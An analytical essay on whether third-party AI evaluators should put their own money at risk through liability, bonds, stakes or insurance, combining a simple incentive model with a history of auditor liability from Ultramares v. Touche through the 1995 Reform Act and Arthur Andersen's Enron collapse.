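# Putting Auditors' Own Money at Risk to Keep Third-Party AI Evaluations Honest

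## What it means to put an AI evaluator's own money at risk

Third-party AI evaluators are organisations that test another organisation's AI models or audit its safety practices. They try to find out, for example, whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives its users, and whether the developer's safeguards withstand attack. Governments, customers and insurers want the answers but can rarely check for themselves. The developer usually chooses the evaluator and often pays it, so an evaluator that reports problems may not be hired again.

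One proposed remedy is to make evaluators lose their own money when their work proves wrong. An evaluator's exposure is the amount it stands to lose, which may take the form of damages after a lawsuit, a bond, a deposit held by software, or the capital of an insurer. Other industries have tried versions of this on accountants, credit rating agencies and product certifiers. Exposure is meant to make evaluators check more carefully, but it may also lead them to turn away risky clients, vouch for less, or hide what they find.

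### Who picks the evaluator and who pays

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside evaluators: teams that run their own tests on unreleased models, reviewers who criticise the company's methods, and subject experts who try a model on tasks from their field. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and risks, and found that 68% were internal. Developers tend to use the same few outside evaluators, some of which take money from the developers whose models they help evaluate.

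The arrangement in which the party under examination chooses and pays its examiner is usually called "auditee pays". It can bend the examiner's judgment even without a bribe. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared auditing regimes in nine industries and described the incentive of auditee-selected auditors as "Lenient for re-selection", whereas auditors appointed by a public body compete on quality. This comparison comes from an idealised table based on earlier research, not from a measurement. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, likewise warn that competition for the auditee's contracts can turn auditing into rubber-stamping, through bias that may be unconscious. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, treat selection and payment as separate sources of compromise, so a rule about fees alone would not address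 selection.

AI evaluators have different policies on accepting payment and other support from AI companies. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, generally asks for fair market value. It refuses work whose pay depends on the outcome, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, charges developers market rates where practical to avoid subsidising them, but caps that income at 10% of its revenue, according to its *We are committed to transparency*. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, accepts no funding from AI companies but uses a significant amount of free model access from them. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts usage credits from six technology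 companies, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the results. This rule protects an assessor's current fee if the findings are unfavorable, but OpenAI still decides whether to hire that assessor again.

Evaluators who decline the fee still depend on developers for access to models. Brundage and colleagues point out that access to future models depends on staying on cooperative terms with developers, which may discourage findings that could jeopardise that access. For example, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves the staff who come on site and decides whether they get any further access they request.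 In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed a separate four-month pilot, perhaps too much for Apollo to reach a definite finding.

### Four kinds of exposure

Money can leave an evaluator by several routes, and they differ in who decides that it failed.

| Form | What the evaluator has at risk | Who judges the failure | When it loses the money | Who receives it |
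|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Its assets, under a legal duty to pay damages | A court, unless the parties settle | After judgment or settlement, often years after the evaluation | Whoever sued |
| Bond | Money or a guarantee it put up in advance | The regulator, arbitrator or other party that the bond's terms name | When that party finds that the stated condition has occurred | The beneficiary in the bond's terms, such as a client or a public fund |
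| Stake | A deposit that a software protocol holds | The protocol's code, or participants who vote under its rules | Once the protocol registers a breach and applies the penalty | Often nobody, because the protocol destroys the deposit ("slashing"); sometimes whoever proved the breach gets a share |
| Insurance capital | The funds from which it pays claims, where evaluator and insurer are one firm or share the loss | The insurer's claims staff, then an arbitrator or court if the claimant disputes their decision | When a covered harm has happened and the claim succeeds | The policyholder or the person it harmed |

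The trigger is the event or finding that costs the evaluator its money, and most of the difficulty is in defining it. Liability usually depends on fault, so a careful evaluator that missed something has a defence. Brundage and colleagues would also protect auditors who follow established practice from lawsuits, through targeted safe harbours. Insurance capital pays out because harm occurred, whether or not any evaluator was careless. A stake works best for breaches that a program can recognise, such as signing two contradictory messages. No program can yet determine whether an evaluator was careless in concluding that a model does not deceive people.

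Who receives the money also matters, because someone has to look for the evaluator's failure. A plaintiff who expects damages has reason to pay for lawyers and experts. If the money goes to no one, nobody has that reason unless the scheme adds a reward.

### When thorough work pays

A simple model gives the amount of its own money an evaluator must have at risk. It covers one evaluation of one AI system and assumes the evaluator cares only about money.

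- q is the probability that the system has a serious flaw.
- dH is the probability that thorough work finds the flaw if there is one, and dL is the same probability for shallow work.
- c is the extra cost of thorough work.
- L is the business the evaluator loses by reporting a flaw.
- s is the probability that a missed flaw comes to light and that the blame reaches the evaluator.
- B is the exposure, the sum the evaluator then loses.

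Suppose the evaluator's work finds flaws with probability d. It expects to lose q × d × L through honest reports and q × (1 − d) × s × B through misses. Moving from shallow to thorough work raises the expected loss from reports by q(dH − dL)L and lowers the expected loss from misses by q(dH − dL)sB. Thorough work therefore pays only if

q(dH − dL)(sB − L) > c.

With no exposure, B is zero and the left side is negative, so the evaluator does shallow work. It would do so even if thorough work cost nothing extra, because every flaw it finds loses it business. The same holds for any exposure so small or so unlikely that sB stays below L. Real evaluators also have other motives, such as concern for reputation, which acts much like additional exposure provided that future clients want a credible report more than a favorable one.

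Suppose, to use invented figures, that one system in ten has a serious flaw (q = 0.1). Thorough work finds it eight times in ten and shallow work three times in ten (dH = 0.8, dL = 0.3). Thorough work costs $200,000 more, and reporting a flaw costs $1 million in lost business. The extra effort finds an additional flaw in one evaluation out of twenty, so each additional flaw costs $4 million to find. With the lost business included, the expected penalty for a miss, sB, must exceed $5 million. B must therefore exceed $10 million if half of all missed flaws are traced to the evaluator (s = 0.5), and $100 million if only one in twenty is (s = 0.05).

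The lower value of s may be more accurate for AI. Brundage and colleagues observe that a correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems. An evaluator can therefore argue that a flaw appeared after its audit. They also find that outside evaluators today mostly measure models and seldom verify specific claims, partly because developers' claims are too vague to verify. An evaluator that hasn't verified a specific claim is hard to blame when something goes wrong.

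Rarer flaws require an even larger B. If one system in a hundred has the flaw and everything else stays the same, B must exceed $82 million at s = 0.5 and $820 million at s = 0.05. The catastrophic failures that worry people most are presumably rare, so a penalty on the evaluator alone is a poor fit for them.

Tying up the money also has a cost. Suppose capital costs 10% a year, again an invented figure, after subtracting any interest the deposit earns. A $10 million bond then costs $1 million a year, and a $100 million bond costs $10 million. If flaws take three years to surface, the deposit has to stay in place that long and the total cost triples.

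A plausible fee for the evaluation itself is around $1 million. According to AllMind's summary of Kahn's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), AVERI was seeking $13 million to fund 14 staff for two years, or about $460,000 per person per year. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, which is two person-years. At AVERI's rate, that would cost a little over $900,000. Adding a year's capital cost would double the $1 million fee in the favourable case and multiply it by about eleven in the unfavourable one.

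Expected forfeitures hardly matter here. A thorough evaluator still misses a fifth of the flaws, and its expected loss is $100,000 per evaluation whether it risks $10 million at s = 0.5 or $100 million at s = 0.05. The difference in cost comes entirely from idle capital. Better logs, incident investigations and precise audit claims all raise s, which on these figures is a far cheaper way to make evaluations rigorous than raising B.

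### What evaluators can afford to lose

AI evaluators are small organisations. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised nonprofits and government-backed institutes together employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI safety evaluation, with roughly 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo. METR's operating budget was around $8.2 million in 2025, according to Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a profile on a nonprofit-data site. The UK AI Security Institute, a public body, is the exception, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

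Funding has grown quickly since. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, lists a $22.7 million grant from October 2026 in its *Funders*.

Developers have far more money than evaluators. An Illinois law that will require outside audits from 2028 applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as MINT Research notes, so METR's 2025 budget is less than 2% of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, put the capital spending of top AI companies at $19 billion to $100 billion. Even METR's $71 million is under 0.4% of the lower figure. A widely used model could easily cause harm that its evaluator could not afford to pay for, even if the developer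 could.

Economists call a party "judgment-proof" if it has too few assets to pay the damages it owes. Steven Shavell analysed the case in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Such a party can lose at most what it owns, so it treats any larger loss as if it were that amount. As a result, it takes too little care and does too much of the risky activity. It also has less reason to buy liability insurance, because the insurance would partly cover damages it would never have paid.

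In the model above, an evaluator with assets A loses the smaller of A and B. If A = $5 million and s = 0.5, thorough work gains the evaluator 0.05 × ($2.5 million − $1 million), or $75,000, which is less than the $200,000 it costs. The gain is the same whether a court threatens the evaluator with a $10 million or a $10 billion penalty, because it can lose only its $5 million.

Shavell also showed that a fault rule reduces the problem, because a party that takes proper care avoids liability entirely instead of only lowering its chance of a loss. On the invented figures, if thorough work is a complete defence, an evaluator needs about $7.1 million in assets at s = 0.5, instead of $10 million. This works only if a court can tell thorough work from shallow work after the fact, which is a lot to assume in a field without settled standards.

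An evaluator with little capital has less to lose from liability than a rich one, so it can charge less for the same sign-off. This problem is worse when the developer pays for its own evaluation, because a developer that shops for a low price or a lenient evaluator will tend to end up with the one that has least to lose. Requiring a bond or stake removes this advantage, since the evaluator must put up the money before the work begins, but it also excludes evaluators that cannot raise the deposit. An outside guarantor could back them for a fee, but would probably want collateral from a young nonprofit.

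METR and Transluce are nonprofits with no owners, so a forfeited bond would come out of donations meant for research. Staff might lose their jobs and donors would lose the work they meant to fund, but no shareholder would lose money. The model includes the assumption that these losses would deter carelessness as well as a loss to owners would, but that is an open question.

### Paying evaluators differently

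Reformers can also try to change L instead of B. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the auditee pay: insurers could pay, as could business customers in high-stakes sectors, or the money could come from pools administered by a regulator or from industry-wide levies. They don't recommend any of these yet because there is little evidence on how well they work. Miles Brundage, who heads AVERI, has also raised the idea of a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research.

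The most concrete plan is Koivula and Tlaie's. Each leading company would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, into a common fund. Koivula and Tlaie compare this amount to the average audit fee of a large listed American company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Assessors would rotate away from a company after a set period. These sums look affordable for developers and large for evaluators, as even the smallest would exceed METR's budget for 2025.

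If the fund only protects evaluators from retaliation (L = 0), the exposure that thorough work requires in the model falls only from $10 million to $8 million at s = 0.5, because the evaluator still bears $200,000 of unrewarded extra cost. The gain is larger if the fund gives more work to evaluators that find real flaws. Reporting a flaw then brings in business, and a gain of more than $4 million per finding would make thorough work pay with no exposure. A fund that can check the work itself could achieve this for less money by paying the $200,000 directly.

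The model leaves out that an evaluator rewarded for finding flaws has reason to exaggerate them. A common fund also leaves the developer in control of access. Koivula and Tlaie ask for sufficient access as a separate condition, along with a protected channel through which assessors can report interference. L may also be much larger than a lost fee if the developer might buy the evaluator, and that prospect would remain no matter who paid for audits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of the four assessors it chose in November 2026, for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

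### Refusing, narrowing and hiding

So far the evaluator has had only two options, thorough or shallow work. It has others, and exposure makes them more attractive.

On the first set of figures, with B at $10 million, a thorough evaluator must recover $200,000 for extra work, $80,000 for expected lost business, $100,000 for expected forfeitures and $1 million for a year's cost of capital, in addition to the ordinary cost of the job. If the client will not pay a fee that covers all of this, the evaluator will decline the job.

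An evaluator with its own money at risk first declines the clients most likely to have serious flaws. For a developer whose systems have a serious flaw half the time, the evaluator's expected forfeitures and lost business rise from $180,000 to $900,000. Brundage and colleagues report that assessors that cannot cover everything now choose partly by expected risk and go where the danger seems greatest. Putting their money at risk gives them a reason to avoid those developers. Brundage and colleagues also note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires independent evaluation only to the extent that signatories can find qualified assessors, so widespread refusal could relieve developers of the duty.

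An evaluator can lower s by narrowing the scope of its report. If the report covers only one version of a model, a list of named tests, or the documents the developer supplied, the evaluator isn't responsible for flaws found elsewhere. Suppose careful wording cuts s from 0.5 to 0.05 while B stays at $10 million. Shallow work under the narrow scope costs the evaluator an expected $65,000 in lost business and forfeitures. Thorough work under the broad scope costs it $380,000, including the extra effort but not the cost of capital. Narrowing is much cheaper, and it leaves sB below L, so the evaluator is again better off finding nothing.

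This is hard to police because some limits are good practice. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions fail. Such conditions help readers but also protect the evaluator, and readers may not be able to tell from the wording which purpose came first.

Collusion becomes possible once the evaluator has found a flaw. Reporting it costs the evaluator $1 million in lost business, while concealing it costs an expected $5 million at s = 0.5 and B = $10 million. The evaluator therefore reports the flaw unless the developer pays it the $4 million difference. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in three days, and a delayed release could cost it far more. The payment could take the form of a consulting contract the following year. The developer also holds most of the evidence, so it can reduce the chance that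 anyone traces the flaw back, which reduces the payment needed. Evaluators might also collude with each other, since in a field of a few hundred people, anyone who exposes a colleague's missed flaw may need others to overlook one of their own next year.

The most awkward case involves only the evaluator. Suppose it approves a model in spring and, while testing the successor in autumn, discovers a flaw it missed. If it reports the flaw, it forfeits B for certain and also loses L, $11 million in all. If it keeps quiet, it expects to lose $5 million. With B at $100 million and s at 0.05, reporting the flaw costs $101 million, while silence still costs an expected $5 million. An exposure large enough to make the first evaluation thorough therefore gives the evaluator a strong reason to hide any flaws it finds later, and the people who know a system best are often those who have evaluated it before.

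A smaller forfeiture for mistakes the evaluator reports itself can restore its incentive to come forward. The evaluator does so if that forfeiture plus L is less than sB. With the first set of figures, the forfeiture must be less than 40% of the bond. With the second, it must be less than 4%, so a scheme with a $100 million deposit would have to return more than $96 million to an evaluator that missed a serious flaw and then reported its mistake.

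## Accountants sued for failed audits, from 1931 to Wirecard

Companies have long paid the auditors of their own accounts, often with shareholders voting on the appointment. The people who rely on the auditors' opinions are mostly lenders and investors the auditors have never met. Courts and legislatures have raised and lowered auditors' exposure to lawsuits several times since 1931, so researchers can compare how auditors behaved when they had more at risk and when they had less.

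### What an auditor owes to strangers

In early 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. certified a balance sheet showing that Fred Stern & Co., a New York rubber importer that depended on borrowed money, had a net worth of about $1 million. Touche supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders. But Stern was insolvent, and its books included some $700,000 in invented debts from customers. The lender Ultramares relied on the certificate and lost money when Stern went bankrupt in 1925. Ultramares sued Touche, and a jury awarded it $187,576, according to EBSCO's *Ultramares Case Establishes Liability for Auditors*.

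New York's highest court overturned the award. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, Chief Judge Cardozo (1931) feared that upholding it would mean a mere slip could expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Clients could still sue for negligence because they had a contract with the auditor, but anyone else had to prove fraud. A jury could infer fraud from an audit so careless that the auditor could not have believed its own opinion.

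Cardozo had ruled the other way nine years earlier, after a public weigher overstated the weight of a load of beans and the buyer overpaid. He held the weigher liable to the buyer even though the seller had hired it. The weigher knew who would pay and for which load, so it could tell in advance how much a mistake might cost. Touche could not know how many lenders would see its certificate or how much they would lend. An AI evaluator whose findings appear in a public system card has the same problem on a larger scale.

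Over the next half century, courts also allowed suits by lenders and investors who the auditor specifically knew would rely on the accounts, as the Manhattan Institute recounts. New Jersey's supreme court went much further in 1983. In *H. Rosenblum, Inc. v. Adler*, it held a negligent auditor liable to any reasonably foreseeable person who properly obtained the accounts and relied on them. California's courts took a similar approach for a few years, but the state's supreme court narrowed auditors' liability again in 1992, and New Jersey did the same in 1995.

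### The auditor's wealth as a bond

*The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability* (Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan, 2020) reports that lawsuits bankrupted Laventhol & Horwath, the seventh-largest American audit firm, in 1990. Several of its partners then went bankrupt themselves.

*Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth* (Dye, 1993) modelled how the prospect of such losses affects an auditor's work. In the model, an auditor owes damages if its work fell below the professional standard and investors lost money as a result, but it can't pay more than it owns. Its wealth therefore acts as a bond that guarantees the quality of the audit.

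In a simplified version with invented figures, meeting the standard costs the auditor an extra $300,000. If it skimps, there is a 5% chance that the accounts prove false and a court finds the work substandard. Investors' losses exceed anything the auditor owns, so it would then lose everything. On average, skimping therefore costs it 5% of its wealth, which is less than $300,000 for any auditor with under $6 million. An auditor with $4 million expects to lose only $200,000 by skimping, so it skimps, while one with $10 million expects to lose $500,000 and meets the standard.

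If regulators then toughen the standard so that meeting it costs $500,000, the dividing line rises to $10 million, and auditors with between $6 million and $10 million in wealth stop complying. A tougher standard can therefore make some audits worse. *Auditors' skill, auditing standards, litigation, and audit quality* reaches a similar result for skill instead of wealth: when standards rise, some low-skilled auditors reduce the quality of their work.

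Dye's model also explains part of the audit fee. An audit gives investors information about the company and a claim on the auditor's wealth if the audit proves substandard, and the fee reflects the value of both. In the example, the claim on the $4 million auditor is worth $200,000 on average.

American data fit the idea that auditors are more careful when they have more wealth to lose. Among 2,287 audit partners whose clients published accounts between 2016 and 2019, those with more valuable houses had a smaller share of clients that later had to correct a material error. A house value one standard deviation higher was associated with a share 0.7 percentage points lower, compared with an average of about 3%. Richer partners may be better auditors, but the pattern also held for partners' gains and losses on the housing market, which have little to do with auditing skill.

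Auditors can also move their wealth out of plaintiffs' reach. Dye (1995), in *Incorporation and the Audit Market*, predicted that if the law lets auditors incorporate, the wealthiest will do so and then take wealth out of their corporations. By the mid-1990s the large American firms had become limited liability partnerships, in which partners generally risk their personal assets for their own negligence but not for their colleagues'. When British firms made the same change, audit quality did not change significantly. Fear of paying for a colleague's mistake seems to have had little effect on quality, though the British result doesn't show whether fear of paying for one's own mistakes matters. A bond held by someone else would prevent auditors from withdrawing the money.

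### The 1995 reform as an experiment

Before 1995, an auditor that bore 10% of the blame for a $100 million fraud could owe the full $100 million if the company had gone bankrupt. Lawyers call this joint and several liability. The U.S. *Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995* kept it mainly for defendants who knowingly broke the law. Other defendants now generally pay in proportion to their blame. In this example, the auditor would owe $10 million, plus up to $5 million more if the other defendants could not pay. The Act also made suits harder to start. Plaintiffs must set out facts that support a "strong inference" of wrongful intent, usually before they can see the defendant's internal documents.

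Researchers measured the effect through going-concern warnings. An auditor adds one to its report when it has substantial doubt that the client will survive the coming year. The warning can frighten lenders and anger the client, which may then hire another auditor. If the auditor stays silent and the company fails, investors have a reason to sue. An AI evaluator that finds a serious flaw faces a similar choice about whether to report it.

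*The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation* (Geiger, 2001) summarises a study of 383 listed companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1991 and 1998. Geiger and K. Raghunandan checked whether the last audit report before each filing included a warning. They controlled for financial stress, company size, whether the company had defaulted on its debts, and the time that passed before the report and the filing. Auditors warned less often after the 1995 Act. Warnings became rarer for companies under little financial stress, where the auditor had more room for judgment.

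When a company goes bankrupt without a warning, its auditor has missed the failure, so this result points to worse reporting. But it doesn't cover companies that survived. Geiger and Raghunandan (2002), in *Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment*, therefore studied 1,871 financially stressed companies, whether or not they later failed. Warnings were less likely in 1996–97 than in 1992–93, and less likely again in 1999–2000. Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama (2006), in *Auditor decision-making in different litigation environments*, then studied a larger sample of bankruptcies, 694 companies from 1991 to 2001. They found the same fall, which was especially steep at the six largest audit firms. Dye's model would suggest this, since the firms with the most money had the most to lose under joint liability.

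These studies lack a comparison group, because the Act applied to the whole country at once, and other things changed around the same time. In 1994 the Supreme Court had barred private plaintiffs from suing anyone for merely aiding a securities fraud, which had been a common way to sue auditors. The economy also boomed in the late 1990s, so a struggling company may have looked more likely to survive than its accounts suggested. The further fall between 1996–97 and 1999–2000 is hard to attribute to a 1995 law alone. But the Act also turned the auditor's duty to assess whether a client would survive from a professional standard into law, which should have produced more warnings.

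The best evidence that liability changes what auditors report comes from California and New Jersey, which each cut auditors' liability to third parties. *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (2013) compared distressed companies in those two states with similar companies elsewhere, before and after each cut. Warnings fell in California and New Jersey relative to the other states, and a single national event is unlikely to explain both declines because the cuts came three years apart. Warnings were also more common in high-liability states generally.

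The risk of being sued may also offset the temptation to go easy on a client that pays a large fee. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, studied individual offices of the five largest firms, where one big client can account for much of the income. They found auditors were tougher on their larger clients than on their smaller ones. A big client's collapse brings bigger lawsuits and more bad publicity, which the auditor has to weigh against the fee. The result doesn't show how much of the toughness came from fear of lawsuits and how much from concern for reputation.

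### More warnings or better audits

An auditor can issue more warnings without learning more about its clients, by warning whenever it is in doubt. Fargher and Jiang, in *Changes in the audit environment and auditors' propensity to issue going-concern opinions*, found that auditors gave more warnings in the years after the corporate collapses of 2000 to 2002, when litigation against auditors increased. The auditors missed slightly fewer failures but raised more false alarms, which can cause a sound company to lose its credit. The effect faded after 2003.

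The same doubt applies to evidence from insurance companies, which must set aside reserves for future claims. Gaver, Paterson and Pacini, in *The influence of auditor state-level legal liability on conservative financial reporting*, studied 3,107 observations of reserves from 1993 to 2004. The data came from private insurers that operated in a single state, so each insurer could be tied to one state's liability rules. They concluded that stricter liability standards lead auditors to demand more cautious reserves. A cautious reserve can still be inaccurate, because an insurer can set aside too much. Lenders do seem to value audits more when the auditors are at greater risk of being sued. Temple University's *What happens when auditors are sued?* reports research by Barbara Su and colleagues in which a higher risk of lawsuits against auditors improved their clients' access to debt.

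Restatements, which are corrections to published accounts, are a more direct measure of errors. Temple University's *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality* (2025) describes a study by Hyun Jong Park and colleagues that used states' decisions to adopt or reject the audit interference rule, which limits an auditor's ability to defend itself by blaming the client's negligence. Adopting the rule puts more of the loss on auditors, and rejecting it puts more on clients. The study compared restatements before and after these decisions, from 2000 to 2015, with restatements in states that made no change.

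Restatements fell when states shifted liability to clients, but did not change significantly when states shifted it to auditors. Clients with more at risk also paid higher audit fees, which suggests they asked for more thorough audits. The effects were strongest among large companies and those with a high risk of litigation. This contrast weakens the case for making AI evaluators bear the loss, although an insignificant result doesn't prove that auditors' liability has no effect. The developer writes the safety claims and controls the evidence, much as the client prepares the accounts, so the same money may do more good if the developer stands to lose it.

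Stricter auditors can also push a problem into areas they do not check. Managers who want to meet a profit target can adjust accounting estimates, which an auditor may refuse to accept, or cut useful spending, which an auditor cannot stop. Jiu, Lin and colleagues found in *Collateral Damage* that after court rulings widened auditors' liability to third parties, auditors became stricter about estimates and clients changed their business operations instead. Other research using changes in state liability rules found less corporate innovation where auditors had become more conservative.

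### What an audit promises

Touche "certified" Stern's balance sheet. After *Ultramares*, American accountants moved away from that word, and the standard report of 1934 gave the auditor's opinion that the accounts "fairly present" the company's position. Today's report is still mostly a standard statement that the auditor followed auditing standards and believes the accounts are fair. Those standards allow some risk of approving false accounts. They mostly require that risk to be "low", and 5% is a common rule of thumb, according to *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025).

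Short, standard wording gives plaintiffs little to attack, and American courts have made it more protective. Honigsberg and colleagues collected federal class actions by shareholders from January 1996 to June 2016. Shareholders filed an average of 223 suits a year, which named an average of 26 auditors. From 2012, only 3% to 6% of each year's suits named an auditor. Courts dismissed more of the claims, and auditors' settlements shrank after a peak around 2000.

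To test whether better audits explained a decline in lawsuits, Honigsberg and colleagues looked only at severe restatements, which cut reported net income by at least 10%. Shareholders became less likely to sue the auditor even over these restatements, especially after 2011. That year, the Supreme Court held in *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* that only someone with "ultimate authority" over a statement can be liable for making it under the main federal rule against securities fraud. An auditor has that authority only over its own report, not over the company's accounts.

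Until then, courts in two of the twelve federal regions had let shareholders sue auditors that took a substantial part in preparing false statements, for example by suggesting how to account for something. In the five years before *Janus*, plaintiffs claimed this kind of participation in more than half of the cases against auditors in those regions, and in none afterwards. Honigsberg and colleagues compared these regions with others and found strong evidence that the ruling reduced auditors' legal exposure. Their data exclude regulators' penalties and suits under state law.

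Fraud rules that depend on intent also protect an auditor that failed to notice anything. Doral Financial, a client of PwC, overstated its pre-tax income by about $920 million. In 2008 a court dismissed the shareholders' claim against PwC because it found it more plausible that Doral had deceived its auditor along with the public. An auditor that had looked harder and found troubling signs would have been easier to sue. Under a similar rule, an AI evaluator would have a reason not to ask for a developer's internal records.

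A negligence rule avoids that problem, but its effect depends on the standard that defines careful work. Rothenberg (2015), in *Auditor Reputation Concerns, Legal Liability, and Standards*, used a model to show that if the standard is lax, liability can weaken an auditor's concern for its reputation. The auditor may then work less hard than it would with no liability. Evaluators and developers will probably have a large say in the first standards for AI evaluation.

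### Which clients auditors turn away

Audit firms have long argued that heavy liability forces them to refuse risky clients, who then can't raise money. Laux and Newman (2009), in *Auditor Liability and Client Acceptance Decisions*, built a model to test this argument. In the model, an entrepreneur who needs money from investors seeks an auditor. The auditor evaluates the entrepreneur, then accepts or declines. The less effort it puts into the evaluation, the more good clients it turns away. If it accepts, it chooses how thoroughly to audit.

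Suppose the law changes so that the auditor expects to pay investors $100,000 more in damages. Investors expect to receive that $100,000, so they offer the entrepreneur better terms worth the same amount. The entrepreneur passes the saving to the auditor as a higher fee, which leaves all three no better or worse off than before. Laux and Newman call this the triangle effect.

Higher damages also make the auditor work more thoroughly after accepting a client, because it has more to lose from a bad audit. Investors then have better information and make better decisions, which makes the entrepreneur's project worth more. The entrepreneur is therefore keener to secure the auditor and raises the fee by more than the extra damages. The auditor now has more to gain from a good client, so it evaluates potential clients more carefully and turns fewer good ones away. In this model, higher damages reduce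 refusals, contrary to what the audit firms say.

Legal fees, criminal penalties and damage to reputation have the opposite effect. If they cost the auditor another $100,000, investors receive none of it and offer no better terms, so raising the auditor's fee is a real cost to the entrepreneur. The job becomes less attractive, and the auditor puts less effort into evaluating the client and refuses more often.

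A stricter legal regime increases both damages and these other costs. Laux and Newman found that auditors refuse clients least often under a moderately strict regime and more often when the law is very weak or very strict.

The result depends on the victims being the same people who finance the client. An AI system can harm people who have no dealings with its developer and so can't offer the developer better terms in exchange for a claim on its evaluator. For the evaluator, damages paid to these people would act much like legal fees. A stake that a protocol destroys would have a similar effect, since nobody receives the money. Exposure is thus more likely to cause refusals in AI than in this model of accounting.

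In Deng and Shibano's (2012) model of accounting audits, from *Auditors' Liability, Investments and Capital Markets*, more liability reduces audit failures and makes capital cheaper for new projects, but it also leads companies to make fewer new profitable investments.

There is limited direct evidence for the theory that liability makes auditors refuse clients. Jiu and colleagues found that after courts widened auditors' liability, many clients moved from smaller auditors to the four largest firms. The smaller auditors may have dropped them, or the clients may have wanted an auditor that could withstand a lawsuit. Either way, the wider liability helped the largest firms, which can afford lawyers and spread their losses over many clients.

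Lawsuits are also expensive for the largest firms. Honigsberg and colleagues cite an estimate by the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, that lawsuits cost audit firms about 15% of their annual revenue. *Securitizing Audit Failure Risk* (2007) proposed that audit firms issue catastrophe bonds to cover a ruinous claim. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. The bonds would let a firm pay damages far beyond its own wealth, but the investors would bear that part of the loss. The firm would stay careful only if the interest it paid depended on the quality of its audits.

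Once only a few large audit firms remain, a government is limited in how severely it can punish any of them. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, four large firms remained, and business groups argued that losing another would damage confidence in financial markets. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to selling illegal tax shelters, federal prosecutors accepted $456 million and deferred a criminal charge that might have destroyed the firm. AI evaluation is starting from a similar position, because developers and governments could not easily replace the handful of specialised organisations that do it.

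### Andersen destroys the Enron files

Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that hid debts and losses in partnerships it controlled. Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. In June 2001, Andersen paid the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) $7 million over its audits of Waste Management's false accounts and accepted an injunction against further violations, so a second scandal could harm it much more than the first.

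On 12 October 2001, as Enron's problems grew, an Andersen lawyer suggested reminding the Enron team of the firm's policy on keeping and discarding documents. Four days later Enron announced a charge of about $1 billion. Andersen soon learned that the SEC had begun an inquiry, and on 23 October the partner in charge of the audit told staff to follow the policy. They shredded paper and deleted emails in large quantities until the SEC's subpoena arrived on 8 November.

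A jury convicted Andersen of obstruction in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing public companies by the end of August. In 2005, when the firm could no longer be saved, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge had not properly told the jury that it could convict only if Andersen knew it was doing wrong.

Andersen had far more to lose than any AI evaluator does today, yet it did not audit Enron carefully. Once Enron began to fail, destroying the evidence was the easiest way to reduce the expected loss, which is consistent with the incentive model. Prosecutors never established how much the fear of civil damages mattered compared with the fear of the regulator or of personal disgrace. The criminal case and the loss of clients brought down the firm before most of the Enron lawsuits were resolved.

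Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires auditors to keep their working papers for at least five years and makes destroying them a crime. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body that inspects auditors of companies listed in the United States. Listed companies pay most of its costs through a compulsory fee. Its inspectors visit the largest firms every year and read the files of audits they select. They can fault an audit even if the client's accounts were correct and no investor lost money.

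The inspectors often find deficiencies. Doxey and colleagues cite a rate of 46%, which the board's chair called "unacceptably high" in 2024. A deficiency usually means that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion, though the accounts may still have been right. Members of companies' audit committees, whose job includes judging the auditor, generally believe that audit quality is very high. If they can't see an audit's weaknesses, a court will struggle to see them years later without the kind of records inspectors read.

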